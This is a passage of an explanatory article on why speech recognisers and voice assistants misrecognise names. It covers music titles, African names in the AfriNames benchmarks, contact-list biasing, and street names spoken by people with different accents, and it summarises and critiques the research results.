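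Not every artist wants an alias. Acts in the electronic genre witch house, with names like GL▲SS †33†H, may use symbols to make themselves hard to search for, and an alias would undo that. The Scottish band Chvrches wanted to be easy to find, and put a "v" in their name so that Google searches for them wouldn't return actual churches. This worked for typed searches but backfired with voice, because the name is still pronounced "churches".

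### Matching requests by sound

Since 2018 researchers have tried to automate for whole catalogues what aliases did for twenty tracks. *Noise Robust Named Entity Understanding for Voice Assistants* (2020) describes a system that compares several readings of a request with a database of known names and tolerates small differences, so "Play Bohemian raspberry" can still lead to "Bohemian Rhapsody". Requests average only about five words, which leaves little context for correcting a wrong word.

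In *Retrieval Augmented Correction of Named Entity Speech Recognition Errors* (2024), Pusateri, Walia and colleagues at Apple used a large language model to help correct misrecognised names. Their system picks out the phrase in the transcript that is probably a name, such as "Bohemian raspberry". It converts the phrase into a list of 40 numbers, with similar lists for phrases that sound alike, and looks for the closest match among 2.6 million music names. The language model then receives the transcript and the match, and either rewrites the request or leaves it unchanged.

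They tested it on invented music requests, which they divided by how popular the names were.

| Word error rate | Popular names | Less popular | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 6.98% | 7.68% | 7.98% |
| Language model alone | 6.90% | 7.58% | 7.84% |
| Language model with a like-sounding name | 4.70% | 4.97% | 4.87% |

The language model hardly helped on its own, but when given a name from the catalogue, it cut the error rate by 33% for popular names and 39% for rare ones. Matching by sound also worked better than matching by meaning. For rare names, the sound-based method ranked the right name first 84% of the time, compared with 79% for a method based on meaning and 60% for one based on shared words.

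When Pusateri and colleagues gave the model five similar-sounding names to choose from instead of one, the results barely changed, and they got worse with one method of picking out names. The model apparently couldn't identify which of several similar names the listener wanted. This kind of matching therefore won't separate "Two High" from "Too High", because only the artist's name or the listener's habits could show which one the listener meant. The version the researchers chose also estimates a name's sound from its spelling, so it may do poorly with 6LACK.

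All the music requests in the test came from computer-generated voices reading short templates. Real listeners hesitate, mumble and have accents, and the test can't show whether the correction works equally well for all of them. A language model that rewrites transcripts can also insert names that nobody said, according to *LOGIC* (2026).

Recordings of real people gave smaller gains. In *Phonetically-Augmented Discriminative Rescoring for Voice Search Error Correction* (Van Gysel, Wu and colleagues, 2025), another Apple team tested requests for films. Their example is "play Pandorum", a 2009 horror film, which the recogniser turns into "play Pandora", so the device opens a music app. Their system searches for likely phrases that sound similar to what the recogniser detected, then compares them with the original audio before choosing one. The word error rate fell from 4.79% to 4.58% on about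 2,000 requests of the form "play" plus a title, and from 5.80% to 5.37% on about 4,000 titles spoken alone.

The two studies aren't directly comparable, because Van Gysel and colleagues used popular film titles and started from a system that already had several layers of correction, so fewer errors were left to fix. Still, their result is a reason not to expect a 39% improvement in everyday home use.

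#### Learning from failed searches

Apple Music's search for typed requests now learns from its users' mistakes. *Multilingual Semantic Retrieval for Apple Music Search* (Aggarwal, Le and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "gnarly by cat's eye", typed by a user looking for "Gnarly" by the group KATSEYE. A speech recogniser could easily produce the same text. The old search found nothing because it compared only words. The new one also compares lists of numbers that represent the request and the catalogue items, much as Google's voice search does.

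It is trained partly on pairs of searches from the same session, one that failed and a reworded one that succeeded. The developers also replaced words with sound-alikes in 20% of the training searches, for example turning "the beatles" into "the beetles". They stored each item's title with past searches that had led people to it, so Bob Dylan's entry includes "bib dillan". These stored searches work much like the aliases of 2017, except that Apple collects them from ordinary use instead of paying people to record them.

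In an 18-day test of the new search across all of Apple Music's national stores, the share of searches with no results fell by 86%. The share of searches that led someone to play, save or share something rose by only 2.28%, or by 7.93% for rare searches. This rise was much smaller because, when Apple Music doesn't have a song, the new search fills the results page with related songs instead of the one the listener asked for.

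This matters more for voice than for typing. A person using a screen can pick the right song from ten results, but a smart speaker has to play one. The developers' main laboratory measure counts a search as successful if the right item appears anywhere in the top ten. Aggarwal and colleagues mention voice requests only as a possible future use. They also say that their efforts to balance the training data don't address fairness between genres, so their test can't show whether hip-hop titles are still harder to find than rock titles.

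#### Newer speech models

Assistants that process sound and text in a single large model may still need such repairs. *LOGIC* reports that these models often struggle with rare names. Listing names in the model's instructions helps, but becomes slow and impractical as the list grows, and a music catalogue has millions of entries.

Some researchers are building systems that rely more on the sound of a request. *Phoneme-First Prediction for LLM-Based Speech Recognition* (2026) trains a language model to write the phonemes it detects before any words, and finds that this makes recognition more accurate. *SSEmb* (2026) skips the transcript and searches with the speech itself, as Google's voice search now does. In principle, a music service that worked this way wouldn't need to spell "Sk8er Boi", though it would still have to recognise how people pronounce it. Neither paper deals specifically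 with music.

Another approach is to have the model look up the performer in the catalogue instead of relying on its memory. *Melo* (2026) describes a music recommendation agent, built on a language model, that works this way. The lookup should prevent the agent from confidently attributing a song to the wrong artist, but it can't help if the title was already wrong beforehand.

### Titles in other languages

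"Despacito", by the Puerto Rican singer Luis Fonsi, was the most-viewed video of 2017 on YouTube, which Google owns, yet a Google Home speaker repeatedly failed to play it for the radio reporter Aarti Shahani. Shahani (2017) recounts in *Why Google Home Has Hard Time Recognizing The Smash Hit 'Despacito'* that she tried the Spanish pronunciation, an anglicised one, the artist's name and spelling out the letters. One attempt got her a Justin Bieber song, and it took 23 requests to get the right one.

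Parag Chordia, a speech expert, suggested that the word "despacito" was missing from the device's vocabulary. Shahani thought she had disproved this when the speaker correctly translated it as "slowly", but the device may have used a different vocabulary for translation than for music. Chordia also suggested that the recogniser had too few examples of people asking for the song, in too few accents. Google declined to explain the failure, and either theory could be right.

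A more basic limitation was that the main speech services of the time required developers to choose one language in advance, so a recogniser set to English had to fit Spanish sounds to English words. Springer and Cramer made non-English titles one of their twelve categories but didn't try to make them easier to find, because recognising two languages at once was still an open research problem. Their study therefore offers no solution for listeners who speak English to the Spotify app but want Spanish-language songs.

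Those listeners often have to mispronounce names they know well. Remezcla, a publication about Latino culture, described the frustration of people who had to ask for the singer Arcángel as "Arc-angel" and for Juan Gabriel as "Wan Gab-ree-el" because the recogniser did not recognise the correct pronunciations.

*Play música alegre* ("play happy music"), a large-scale analysis of voice-assistant requests, separates mixing languages within a request from borrowing foreign words and from using foreign names. The distinction is useful for music. Someone who makes the mixed request in the paper's title could ask for the same thing entirely in English or entirely in Spanish, but a listener who wants "Despacito" can't translate the song's name without asking for a different song.

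Several assistants now accept more than one language, but nobody appears to have published a test of Alexa+, the rebuilt Siri or Gemini for Home with non-English or mixed-language song titles. The closest recent evidence is *CoSE-E* (2026), which tested recognisers on business speech that mixed English with Spanish, French or German. The error rate for names, numbers, addresses and similar details was 15.6% in mixed speech and 10.4% in English. Most of the increase came from items such as identification codes and web addresses. For names alone, the error rate was no higher in mixed speech (13.9%) than in English (14.7%).

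This result is encouraging for requests that contain a Spanish artist's name, but song titles can be harder to recognise. Many titles are ordinary phrases in the other language, so the recogniser has to handle several foreign words in a row rather than one name.

Results also vary between languages. *τ-Multilingual* (2026) tested voice agents in six languages and found that their task completion rate was 18.8 percentage points lower in Korean than in English, and 9.5 points lower in Mandarin. The rates in Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi were not significantly lower. In Korean, systems that received the same kinds of request as text completed 82.0% of tasks, while the voice systems completed 40.9%. Apple Music's typed search also made its smallest gains in Japan, China and South Korea. Its developers attribute this to differences in writing systems and in how people transcribe foreign names.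 When a K-pop fan asks for a Korean title, the assistant could therefore misinterpret the speech or fail to find the song in the catalogue.

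## African names: the AfriNames tests

*AfriNames* (Olatunji, Afonja and colleagues, 2023) tests how well speech recognisers handle African names. In its introductory example, a Nigerian with a strong Yoruba accent asks Siri to play "Trouble Sleep Yanga Wake Am" by Fela Anikulapo Kuti, one of Africa's most celebrated musicians. Siri replies that it couldn't find "trouble sleep younger we" by "Fela and Kolapo Coochie".

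Siri got "trouble", "sleep" and "Fela" right and replaced much of the rest with similar-sounding English words. Kuti's name doesn't have the trick spelling that makes 6LACK hard to find, so the failure must have begun with the transcription. The example can't show whether the accent or the unfamiliar words caused it, and an American fan of Fela might have received the same reply. The cause matters to developers because recordings of Nigerians saying everyday things would help with the accent but might contain few of the names.

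### How the test was built

Public speech collections at the time contained few African names, so Olatunji and colleagues created their own sentences. They used software to find the names of people, places and organisations in existing text, and chose 140 sentences that still read naturally when those names were replaced. They used these sentences as templates, filling each one 200 times with names picked at random from a list of about 100,000 African names, which gave 28,000 sentences.

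About 90,000 of the names came from records of the transatlantic slave trade between 1808 and 1863. Most of the others were Nigerian names from textbooks, baby-name websites, interviews, social media and an earlier collection of Igbo names. The old records greatly increased the variety of names, but some of their spellings may be unfamiliar today. The test may be harder than calling someone from a contact list, because readers have to guess how to pronounce names they have never seen, whereas people usually know how to say their friends' names.

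The sentences became part of a larger collection of African-accented English, which Olatunji, Afonja and colleagues (2023) describe in *AfriSpeech-200*. The collection contains 200 hours of sentences read aloud by 2,463 people from 13 countries. Most of the speakers are Nigerian. About 30% of the recordings use the templates.

The name test used 2,364 recordings on general subjects. Software found no names in 1,029 of them, and 229 contained a name from the African list.

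| System | WER, no names | WER, African names |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper (large) | 18.7% | 41.2% |
| Microsoft Azure | 27.3% | 50.9% |
| Amazon | 27.9% | 55.6% |
| Google | 46.4% | 70.0% |

All four systems had word error rates 22 to 28 points higher on the sentences with African names. The same pool of African speakers read both kinds of sentence, so a general difficulty with their accents can't explain the difference. The first column is a less reliable measure of how well the systems handle the accents, because the speakers also read punctuation marks aloud, and writing "comma" where the correct text has "," may count as an error.

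Names are difficult to recognise, but African names seem to be harder than others. Whisper's error rate was 30.0% on the 971 sentences in which the software confidently found a name. If these include the 229 sentences with African names, as the paper's description implies, the error rate on the other 742 was about 27%. That is eight points above the rate for sentences without names, compared with more than 22 points for the sentences with African names. The estimate is rough because some of the 742 sentences probably contain African names that weren't on the list.

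### From "Ifeadigo" to "Diego"

One test sentence was "Ifeadigo has been living at Kaduna with his wife Chiamaka Orajimetochukwu." Microsoft's system returned only "if you're diego". Amazon's turned "Ifeadigo" into "if you did good" and "Chiamaka" into "she america".

Olatunji and colleagues blame the commercial systems' language models. "Ifeadigo" would hardly ever appear in their training text, so the systems choose the common name "Diego", which sounds like the end of "Ifeadigo" but fits the recording less well. The two names sound different, unlike "Two High" and "too high", so the language model apparently overrode evidence in the recording.

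The companies don't disclose how their systems work, so this explanation is an inference, but other results in the paper support it. Two versions of wav2vec 2.0, which spells words out in letters, wrote "fia digo" and "ifia digu". Both are wrong but keep much of the name's sound. An assistant that searched a contact list by sound could probably find Ifeadigo from "ifia digu", but would be unlikely to find it from "if you're diego". The researchers suspect that Microsoft's system left out the rest of the sentence because its confidence had fallen below a threshold.

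When names are long, the WER can overstate how many were missed, as Whisper's version of the sentence shows. Whisper got three of the four names wrong, writing "ifeardigun", "shiamaka" and "or rajimu to chukwu", and got everything else right, including the city of Kaduna. The transcript still has six errors in eleven words, a WER of 55%, because splitting the surname into four words counts as one substitution and three insertions.

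### Training a recogniser on African names

Olatunji and colleagues then fine-tuned the medium-sized version of Whisper by training the existing model further on a smaller, specialised set of 21,682 recordings from their collection.

| Test material | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| Words in sentences without names | 20.6% | 17.2% |
| Words in sentences with any name | 35.2% | 19.8% |
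| Words in sentences with listed African names | 48.8% | 10.8% |
| Characters in those African names | 91.3% | 70.4% |

The paper's abstract reports an 81.5% improvement on sentences with African names. That figure appears to compare the 10.8% error rate in the table with 58.4%, a different recogniser's error rate on sentences with any kind of name. The drop from 48.8% to 10.8% is a 77.9% improvement, which the paper also reports. The two percentages are close, so this slip matters less than what the model had learned.

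After fine-tuning, sentences with African names were the easiest in the test, including those with no names at all. Learning the names alone could hardly explain this, but learning the sentence templates could. The researchers kept the speakers in the training and test recordings separate, but neither paper mentions doing the same for the templates. If 30% of the training recordings used templates, each of the 140 templates appeared about 46 times in training. The model could have nearly memorised the words around the name, and so transcribed most of a test sentence correctly whatever name it contained.

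Other figures in the table fit this explanation. The names were drawn at random from such a large pool that most of the people's names in the test sentences were probably new to the model, though the sentences around them were familiar. Character error on the names fell by only 23%, compared with 78% for word error across whole sentences. By the same rough calculation as before, the WER for sentences with other names fell from about 31% to 23%, a much smaller gain than for the listed African names. Training on 100 of the templates and testing on the other 40 could measure the templates' effect.

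Adaptation to the speakers' accents probably accounts for little of the improvement. The sentences without names were spoken in the same accents, but the model's error rate on them fell by only 3.4 points, compared with 38 points on the sentences with African names.

#### Are 70% of the letters really wrong?

A character error rate of 70.4% suggests that the fine-tuned model still got nearly every African name badly wrong. That is hard to reconcile with a word error rate of 10.8%. Four of the eleven words in the sentence about Ifeadigo are names, so getting those four wrong would alone give a word error rate of 36%.

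The way the researchers isolated the names may explain the conflict. They ran name-finding software on both the correct text and the recogniser's transcript, joined the names found in each, and compared the two strings of letters. If the software overlooked a name in the transcript, every letter of that name counted as missing, even if the recogniser had spelled it correctly.

For the Ifeadigo sentence, the fine-tuned model wrote the first three names correctly and "orahjimu tochukwu" for the fourth. It got two letters wrong out of 37, a character error of about 5%. If the software had missed the wife's two names in the transcript, the character error would have been 62%. The true character error is therefore probably lower than 70.4%, but nobody can tell how much lower without checking the transcripts. The share of names spelled exactly right would be a more useful figure, but the paper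 doesn't give it.

Fine-tuning also raised the model's WER on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, from 16.6% to 35.1%, according to *AfriSpeech-200*. Differences in formatting may account for some of this increase, since Whisper models usually have a WER far below 16.6% on those recordings. Still, a company that fine-tuned its only English recogniser this way could make it worse for other customers. The company could reduce this risk by mixing the new recordings with the old ones, or by using the fine-tuned model only for people who benefit from it.

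### Newer recognisers still miss the names

The 2023 results are for an earlier generation of systems. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (Ashungafac, Sanni and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 more recent recognisers on several kinds of African-accented English. One set, also called AfriNames, contains 6,307 new recordings of African names, numbers and spoken commands such as "transfer $500 to my HSBC account". Fourteen of the 19 systems had a WER above 40% on this set. The results for names alone are much worse than the combined figure.

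| System | Names | Commands | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Transcribe | 60.1% | 27.6% | 20.2% |
| Microsoft Azure | 67.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o Transcribe (OpenAI) | 67.4% | 46.7% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 67.4% | 36.9% | 16.4% |
| Whisper (large, version 3) | 73.1% | 31.6% | 18.1% |
| Chirp 3 (Google) | 84.9% | 40.2% | 24.8% |
| Sahara V2 (Intron) | 12.4% | 7.9% | 4.3% |

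All 17 systems from companies other than Intron had error rates between 60% and 85% on names. These rates are higher than those in the 2023 test, but that doesn't mean recognisers have got worse, because the recordings of names average about 2.5 seconds, compared with nearly 11 seconds in the earlier collection. Names therefore make up more of each recording, and fewer easy words bring the error rate down. The shorter recordings are also more like a real request to call someone. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a large model that takes in sound directly, did no better with names than Microsoft's dedicated speech service, so the assistants' move towards such models won't necessarily solve the problem.

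The low error rates for numbers suggest that the speakers' accents were not the main obstacle. But the comparison isn't exact, because numbers use a small set of very common words, and the recordings of numbers and commands were longer and covered more accents. The test also included no Western names and no speakers from outside Africa.

Sahara V2's 12.4% is a striking exception, but all five researchers work for Intron, which makes Sahara and created the set of names, numbers and commands. Sahara was trained on a wide range of African English, which may explain its lead. But an earlier version had a WER of just 1.8% on the commands and 24.2% on the names, so it may have learned from similar commands. The researchers tested it on recordings they had held back from training, but these could still share sentence patterns with the training data, as the 2023 study shows. A test by outsiders,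 with new sentences and names, would help show how much of Sahara's advantage carries over to ordinary use.

### When people get the names wrong too

AfriNames had correct transcripts from the start because people read prepared sentences, but for ordinary conversation someone has to listen and write down the names. Husain, Pandey and Singh (2026) found in *Beyond WER* that professional transcribers made mistakes with local foods, bands and cultural references they didn't know. The speakers came from India, Indonesia and Latin America and were practising English with an app from the researchers' company, Stimuler.

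After reviewing cases where the transcribers and the machines disagreed, the researchers decided that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was closer to what people had said, so they used its transcripts as the correct answers for both training and testing. A person checked 250 recordings from each region, but the paper doesn't report how often the original transcribers were wrong. If Gemini always misspells a band's name the same way, a model trained on its transcripts will learn the misspelling, and the test will count it as correct. Transcribers from the speakers' own regions could catch such mistakes.

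The study measured entity recall, the share of names spelled exactly right in the transcript. Stimuler's existing recogniser had a WER of 13% for Indian speakers but got only 54% of their names right. Whisper got 79%. Fine-tuning another model, Qwen2.5-Omni, raised its recall across the three regions from 65–71% to 80–85%.

They also fine-tuned it on two selections of 10,000 recordings from each region, one random and one favouring sentences whose transcripts contained signs of a name, such as two capitalised words in a row. The random recordings raised recall by 9 to 11 points, and the name-rich ones added a further 3 to 4. Both selections came from speakers in the same region, so the extra gain must come mainly from the choice of sentences. The first 9 to 11 points can't be attributed to a single cause, because about a quarter of the random recordings also contained names. The recordings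 were of conversations, whereas the 2023 study inserted different names into a few templates, so these results are better evidence that training on names helps.

### Separating the name from the accent

A test could separate the effects of accent and name by having Nigerians and Americans read the same sentences, once with names such as "Laura" and once with names such as "Chiamaka". The 2023 AfriNames test can show that African names add errors beyond any caused by accent, but it had only African speakers, so it can't show whether other speakers saying those names would be recognised more accurately. Husain and colleagues' main results can't separate the two effects at all, because the accents and many of the names came from the same regions.

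Gaido, Negri and Turchi (2022), in *Who Are We Talking About?*, come closest to this design, using speeches made in English in the European Parliament. The speaker and the person named often have different nationalities, as when a German member mentions a French president. The researchers recorded both nationalities for every name and trained their own recogniser, so they could control how often each name appeared in its training data.

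How often a name appeared in the training data mattered most. The recogniser got 55.8% of names right if they had appeared at least three times, and 4.6% of rarer names. British names had appeared about twice as often as others, so the researchers removed some training examples to make the averages equal and retrained the model three times. It still got 42.9% of British names right, compared with 29.1% of the others. It tended to make foreign names look English, for example by turning "Jensen" into "Youngsen". In a similar experiment that balanced the speakers' nationalities, it got 29.9% of names right when British members said them and 33.3% when others did.

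These results suggest that a name's origin matters more than the speaker's accent, but the evidence is thin. Judging from the percentages, the test contained about 130 name words, only 21 of them British, so the gap between British and other names is about three words. Members of the European Parliament are also practised public speakers, and their accents may cause fewer recognition errors than the Yoruba accent in the Fela Kuti example.

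Gaido and colleagues also trained a version of the recogniser on several European languages besides English. Its accuracy on non-British names from languages in the training data rose from 33% to 50%. Adding Yoruba or Igbo speech might also help it recognise "Anikulapo" and "Chiamaka", since it would learn how those languages spell their sounds. The researchers didn't test African languages.

A Yoruba name may be less of an obstacle in a Yoruba sentence, where its sounds and spelling follow the same rules as the words around it. *AfriVox-v2* (Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji, 2026) provides some indirect evidence for this. It tested recognisers on speech in about twenty languages, most of them African. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a WER of 31.7% on sentences with names and 32.8% on general ones, and three systems from the Omnilingual family also showed almost no difference. However, Intron's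 own Sahara-v2 did much worse on sentences with names (23.1% against 16.1%). The paper also measured errors in whole sentences, which can hide errors in the names.

Recognisers can still get names wrong when people speak their own language. *Nufo* (2026), a test of recognisers for the West African language Ewe, gives the example of "Solomo" (Solomon), which was transcribed as "solo". The researchers think the training data contained too few such names.

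## Calls to the wrong person: picking a name from a contact list

A phone asked to call Chiamaka has an advantage over the recognisers in the AfriNames tests because it stores a list of people its owner might want to call. General transcription software has no such list. Language Log's *Name-transcription slop* (2025) describes how YouTube's automatic captions for a radio show's closing credits changed Micah Loewinger to "Michael Owinger" and Brooke Gladstone to "Broo Gladstone". A phone with both people in its contacts could probably have recovered their names, since few other entries would sound so similar.

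The assistant works out how each name in the contact list is likely to sound, usually from its spelling, then raises the scores of those names and picks the best match. This makes garbled names less common. But when recognition fails, an assistant that strongly favours the owner's contacts is more likely to call the wrong one, whereas an assistant without a list might reply that it can't find "if you're diego".

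### How the list changes the scores

*Personalized Speech recognition on mobile devices* (McGraw, Prabhavalkar and colleagues, 2016) described a Google recogniser small enough to run on a phone without an internet connection. Its vocabulary held about 64,000 words, so it lacked many unusual names, such as Darnica Cumberland, the paper's example. The team replaced contact names in the language model's training text with a placeholder, a method from *Improved recognition of contact names in voice commands* (Aleksic, Allauzen and colleagues, 2015). The model learned that a contact often follows a word like "text" or "email", without learning any particular name. When someone spoke to the phone, the recogniser filled the placeholder with that person's contacts.

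The recogniser could also raise the scores of those names when a name was likely, for example after the assistant had asked "Who would you like to email?" Google was already making this kind of adjustment for other situations. In *Bringing contextual information to google speech recognition*, Aleksic, Ghodsi and colleagues (2015) changed the weights of a small set of phrases to suit the context and reported better accuracy in live use.

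McGraw and colleagues tested both steps on about 1,200 recordings that contained only a contact's name.

| Contacts supplied | Word error rate, names added | Word error rate, names added and boosted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3% | – |
| 2 | 30.0% | 12.8% |
| 50 | 38.2% | 17.7% |

Adding 50 names to the vocabulary removed nearly half of the errors, and raising those names' scores removed more than half of the remaining errors. The supplied names always included the right one, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers chose the others. A real contact list often contains relatives with the same surname or friends with similar first names, so picking the right name from it may be harder than in this test.

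Engineers can combine a list with a newer, single-network recogniser in much the same way. Hu, Bruguier and colleagues (2019), in *Phoneme-Based Contextualization for Cross-Lingual Speech Recognition in End-to-End Models*, give the rule. For each candidate text y, the system calculates

score(y) = log P(y | x) + λ log P_C(y)

and chooses the candidate with the highest score. P(y | x) is the probability that the recogniser gives the text after processing the recording x. P_C(y) is its probability according to the context, such as the contact list, and λ sets how much the context counts. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so this extends the arithmetic that made "too high" beat "Two High".

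Suppose a caller says "Call Niamh", correctly pronouncing the Irish name as "neev". Her contacts also include Neil, whose name differs only in its last sound. The figures below are invented, and the logarithms are base 10.

| Candidate | Recogniser score | Context score | Total, λ = 1 | Total, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call me | −0.4 | −2.0 | −2.4 | −4.4 |
| Call Neil | −0.7 | −1.0 | −1.7 | −2.7 |
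| Call Niamh | −2.3 | −1.0 | −3.3 | −4.3 |

Without the contact list, the recogniser would write "call me". With it, the phone calls Neil instead of Niamh, because his name is much more common in the training data and the letters of "Niamh" rarely go with the sound "neev" in English. Doubling λ raises Niamh's score above that of "call me" but doesn't narrow the gap with Neil, because both are contacts and have the same context score. The gap stays at 1.6, a factor of about 40.

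The phone could give a higher context score to people the caller rings often. With λ at 1, though, she would have to ring Niamh more than 40 times as often as Neil for the phone to pick Niamh. Storing the right pronunciation would help more. If the phone stored "neev" and this raised Niamh's recogniser score to −0.5, Niamh would outscore Neil at either weight.

The system can also discard a name before comparing it with the others. The survey *End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2023) explains that single networks keep only a short list of candidates as they build up the text. If "Ni" scores badly, the network may discard it before the boost for "Niamh" takes effect. Hu and colleagues therefore spread the boost over the parts of a word and remove it if the later parts don't match.

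If the boost is too strong, the recogniser writes listed names that nobody said. *WeNet 2.0* (2022), which describes a toolkit for building recognisers, includes a small test of this on Mandarin speech, with 107 recordings that contained listed names and 107 that didn't. In the version without a separate language model, a boost of 5 cut the error rate on the recordings with names from 14.9% to 7.7% and left the rate on the others at 7.5%. A boost of 10 cut the rate on the recordings with names to 6.5% but raised the rate on the others to 8.1%.

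Assistants can reduce this risk by boosting names only after words that usually come before a name. According to the survey *Recent Advances in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition* (2021), an English recogniser usually does poorly with the names in a Chinese person's contacts, but having the list helps, and helps more after "call", "email" or "text". After "call", the next word is so likely to be a contact that a strong boost does little harm, though it still can't help the assistant tell apart two contacts such as Niamh and Neil.

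### Why spelling is a poor guide to sound

People rarely enter pronunciations in their address books, so software has to predict them. McGraw and colleagues trained a small network on words paired with pronunciations that people had written down. The network took up about 500 kilobytes, compared with 70 megabytes for an older type of system, so it could run on the phone and predict the pronunciation of a new contact's name there.

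A network trained on English words learns that "j" usually sounds as it does in "jam", that "x" at the start of a word sounds like "z", and that "m" and "h" don't combine to make a "v". These patterns give the wrong sounds for Jorge, Xiomara and Niamh, whose spellings follow Spanish and Irish rules. Bruguier, Peng and Beaufays (2016) add in *Learning Personalized Pronunciations for Contact Name Recognition* that many names have no commonly accepted spelling or pronunciation, so even a good set of rules will sometimes fail.

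Callers may also pronounce the same name differently. Jorge's Spanish-speaking mother may say "HOR-heh", while a colleague says "George". If the phone relies on English spelling rules, it may recognise the colleague's pronunciation more easily than the mother's, although hers is correct. This can happen even when the recogniser handles both their accents well in ordinary sentences.

#### Mapping French sounds onto English ones

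Hu and colleagues (2019) tried to solve this by boosting sounds instead of spellings. They trained one network on 35 million English recordings, about 27,500 hours, to produce both pieces of words and phonemes. During training, they often presented rare words as phonemes so that the network would learn to transcribe them by sound.

One example is a request for directions to Créteil, a city near Paris. The system looks up the name in a French pronunciation dictionary and replaces each French phoneme with a similar English one. It then raises the score of the resulting sequence. If the network detects those sounds in the recording, the system writes "Créteil" in its French spelling. The network doesn't need French training data.

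The researchers tested it on about 1,000 requests for directions, read by a computer voice. For each request, they supplied a list of 1,000 French words that included the name of the right place.

| Type of network | Word error rate, no list | Word error rate, with list |
|---|---|---|
| Single letters | 36.0% | 32.8% |
| Pieces of words | 38.3% | 30.0% |
| Pieces of words and phonemes | 35.9% | 26.9% |

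Without the list, the system wrote "directions to shaw city" for Champs-Élysées. With it, the system typically erred by picking another French name, such as Citroën instead of Saint-Honoré. The list barely changed accuracy on ordinary English speech.

The length of the list mattered more than the type of network. When the list contained only the right name, the error rate was 9.1%, and it rose quickly as the researchers added other French words. This suggests that the method handled the French sounds fairly well and that similar names caused most of the remaining errors. A contact list of a few hundred people falls between the shortest and longest lists.

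The method would be harder to apply to contacts because it needs to be given the language each name comes from. Hu and colleagues knew that all their places were French. An address book doesn't list the language of each name, and a contact called Jean could be a French man or an English woman. The test also used synthetic speech, so it didn't measure how well the method works for real callers, who might say "Créteil" with a French accent, an American one or something in between.

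#### Letting users supply the pronunciation

Bruguier and colleagues had the recogniser learn from callers' corrections. If a caller says "Niamh", gets Neil and then chooses Niamh by hand, the system can link the recorded sounds to the entry the caller wanted. The new pronunciation was ready to use within minutes. Personal pronunciations cut word errors on difficult contact names by 15%, which would lower an error rate of 40% to 34%. The method suits people whose pronunciation differs from the usual one, but it can learn only after it has got a name wrong.

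Since 2021 Google has also let people teach its Assistant names directly. According to 9to5Google, users open the settings, select a contact and say the name, and the Assistant gets better at recognising and pronouncing it. Google said it wouldn't keep the original recording. Android Police's *good news ryne now google assistant should stop calling you ryan* (2021) notes that Google Contacts already had a field for phonetic spellings, but the new option was more thorough. The option could help people who now have to mispronounce their relatives' names.

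People whose devices lack such a setting can try two workarounds suggested by WTOP's *Data Doctors*: creating an extra "nickname or dummy" contact, or putting a phonetic spelling in the notes, which some assistants may read. Each name has to be fixed separately, so somebody with forty Yoruba or Vietnamese names in their phone may have to spend an evening on a task that somebody whose contacts are mostly called Emily and Jack can skip.

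### Contact names in large speech models

An assistant built on a large language model can receive the contact list in its prompt, since an address book is much shorter than a music catalogue. But most of the names are irrelevant to any one request, and some may sound like the right one.

In *Contextual Biasing for LLM-Based ASR with Hotword Retrieval and Reinforcement Learning*, Kong, Hou and colleagues (2025) describe an Alibaba system that compares the recording with a large vocabulary of names and passes only the most likely ones to the model. They then train the model with a reward based on the accuracy of both the names and the whole transcript, which should discourage it from inserting a listed name that nobody said.

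Apple's *Contextualization of ASR with LLM Using Phonetic Retrieval-Based Augmentation* describes a system that retrieves names by their sound. On a voice-assistant task, it made up to 73.6% fewer errors on names than a system with no list. In McGraw and colleagues' 2016 test, supplying and boosting 50 contacts had already cut word errors on names by 75% compared with supplying none. The tests and measures differ, so the figures don't show which system is better, but they suggest that much of the improvement comes from having the names at all, whatever the method.

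Other researchers give the model information about how names sound. *PAC* (2025) includes both spellings and phonemes in the prompt, so a model could receive "Niamh" alongside the sounds of "neev". *PAC* argues that separate retrieval by sound adds delay and complexity. *PARCO* (2025) also uses phonemes, mainly to tell similar-sounding names apart. Both methods need correct phonemes. If software derives them from English spelling rules, the model may receive "NEE-am" for Niamh, which will make it less likely to choose the right contact.

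Developers can also leave the prompt alone and change how the recogniser chooses its output. *LOGIC* applies the bias to the scores a model gives each possible next piece of text, which brings the weighted sum from 2019 into a large speech model. In *Peeking Into The Future For Contextual Biasing*, Selvakumar, Tseng and colleagues (2025) have a recogniser predict several pieces ahead and use those predictions to score each name on the list. This should help with a name whose first letters look unlikely, such as "Niamh". The method cut word errors on names by up to 50%, but the Samsung researchers tested it on recordings of audiobook readers, who usually speak more carefully than people asking a phone to call someone. Their recogniser was also not a large language model.

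### The same 29 street names from 78 speakers

In *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That*, Zhou, Bartelds and colleagues (2026) had people with different language backgrounds say the same names, which the AfriNames tests did not do. Each of the 78 participants, all recruited in the United States, recorded 29 San Francisco street names, saying "I'm on" before each one. Some of the names are Spanish in origin, such as Arguello and Junipero Serra, and others are familiar English words or names, such as Washington and Twin Peaks.

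The researchers ran the 2,262 recordings through 15 speech models from OpenAI, Deepgram, Google and Microsoft and measured how often each model got the street name right. They accepted spellings that sound the same, such as "Caesar Chavez" for "Cesar Chavez", and checked by ear that the participants had said the names recognisably. The largest version of Whisper had a word error rate of 14% on these recordings but got 27% of the street names wrong.

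The paper reports that the models got 44% of the street names wrong on average. Together AI's *How speech models fail where it matters the most* (2026), a company post about the same research, puts the average at 39%. Neither source explains the difference. Both report that the models got 64% of names right for people whose only primary language was English and 46% for non-English primary speakers.

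The 46% probably describes only ten people. Of the participants, 19 named English as their only primary language, 49 named English and another language, and ten named only other languages. The paper sometimes discusses the last two groups together, but if all 59 people in them had averaged 46%, overall accuracy would have been about 50%. The reported error rates imply an overall accuracy of 56% or 61%. The 49 multilingual speakers must therefore have averaged about 55% or 63%, much closer to the English-only speakers if the company's figure is right.

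A couple of strong accents or poor microphones could move the average of only ten speakers by several points. Still, the gap appeared with all four companies' models, and everybody read the same list, so differences between names can't explain it. Accent is the most likely cause. The researchers found no significant effect of age or gender.

#### Supplying the whole list

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether context would help the models that accept a prompt. Telling them that the user was about to give an address made them more likely to write a street name, but made almost no difference to accuracy. When the prompt listed all 29 names, average accuracy reached 76%.

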